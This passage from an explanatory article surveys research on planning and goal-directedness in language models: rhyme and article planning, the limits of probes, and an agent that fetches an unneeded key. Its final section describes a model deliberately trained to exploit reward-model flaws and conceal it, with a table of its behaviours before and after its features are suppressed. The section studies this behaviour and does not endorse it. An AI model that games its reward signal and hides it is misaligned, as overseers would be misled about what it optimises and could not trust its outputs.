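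Later studies disagree about how common this kind of planning is. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require that something inside the model both cause it to produce a later word (forward planning) and shape the words in between so that the later word fits (backward planning).

Researchers tested the Qwen-3 family of open models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly. Its active features for "accountant" helped produce "an", and it did worse when the researchers switched such features off.

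Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme in couplets about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it easier to reach, so Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning without clear backward planning.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found both kinds in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took couplets the models had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second line, and asked the models for the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have contained some clue to it.

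Different tests may explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues looked for any effect above chance in lines the models had written normally. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether forcing a new target on the model changed the line enough to help. A model with a weak tendency to prepare for the ending could pass the first test and fail the second.

Other results suggest that planning depends on a model's size. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports no evidence of planning when Gemma-2-2B, a small model, wrote a similar poem. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds signs of a planned rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested, but not in the smaller ones. It relies on *probes*, simple classifiers used to predict a fact from the network's activity. A probe can show that a fact is present without showing that the model uses it. Hanna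 and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where a probe could predict later numbers even though the model isn't planning them.

They also found that Qwen-3 uses different mechanisms to choose articles and rhymes, and concluded that its planning abilities are piecemeal. This fits Belrose and Pope's picture of many separate habits better than it fits STRIPS, which used one procedure for every goal. Larger models might still have a more unified mechanism.

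### A useless key

A person can also give a language model its goal in the prompt, much as the SRI group gave STRIPS a formula. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. The researchers used probes to recover a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the model's own position and the goal. After the model reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information about this map and more about the next move.

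In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key.

In STRIPS, a key that no longer opened anything would not appear in any subgoal. The language model's knowledge that keys are usually useful seems to come with some tendency to fetch them, so its knowledge and goals are not fully separate. A simpler possibility is that the prompt's explanation of keys and doors acted as a hint that the key was needed.

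### A goal that researchers put there

The clearest case of a lasting aim comes from a language model that other researchers trained to have one. During training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers. The researchers trained the language model on made-up documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal that it was doing so. It began to exploit the other flaws as well.

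Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represented the flaws. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text mentioned them. When the researchers presented 100 short questions and statements as messages to an AI assistant, it was active for all 100. Without the chat format, it was active for one. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

| Behavior | Directly trained? | Normally | With the features suppressed |
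|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem it has just written | No | 48% | 12% |
| Lists law schools, then advises calling 911 about crimes | No | 42% | 6% |
| Lists law schools, then advises voting | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Names one ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

Training generalized widely, since the model exploited flaws that it had only read about. But it also produced a narrow habit, with most of the push toward "chocolate" coming from features that respond to cooking in general and do not depend on the features for reward-model flaws. Belrose and Pope's account fits the chocolate habit well. It fits less well with the rest of the table, where the same few features influence quite different behaviors.

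This still differs from a STRIPS goal formula. The model had knowledge of the flaws with or without the chat format, but the features were consistently active only when it was playing the assistant, so the aim seems to belong to that character rather than to the whole network. The aim also did not determine everything the model did, since it still gave a proper list of law schools before adding its advice. Researchers had trained this aim into the model on purpose, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary training would produce anything similar.
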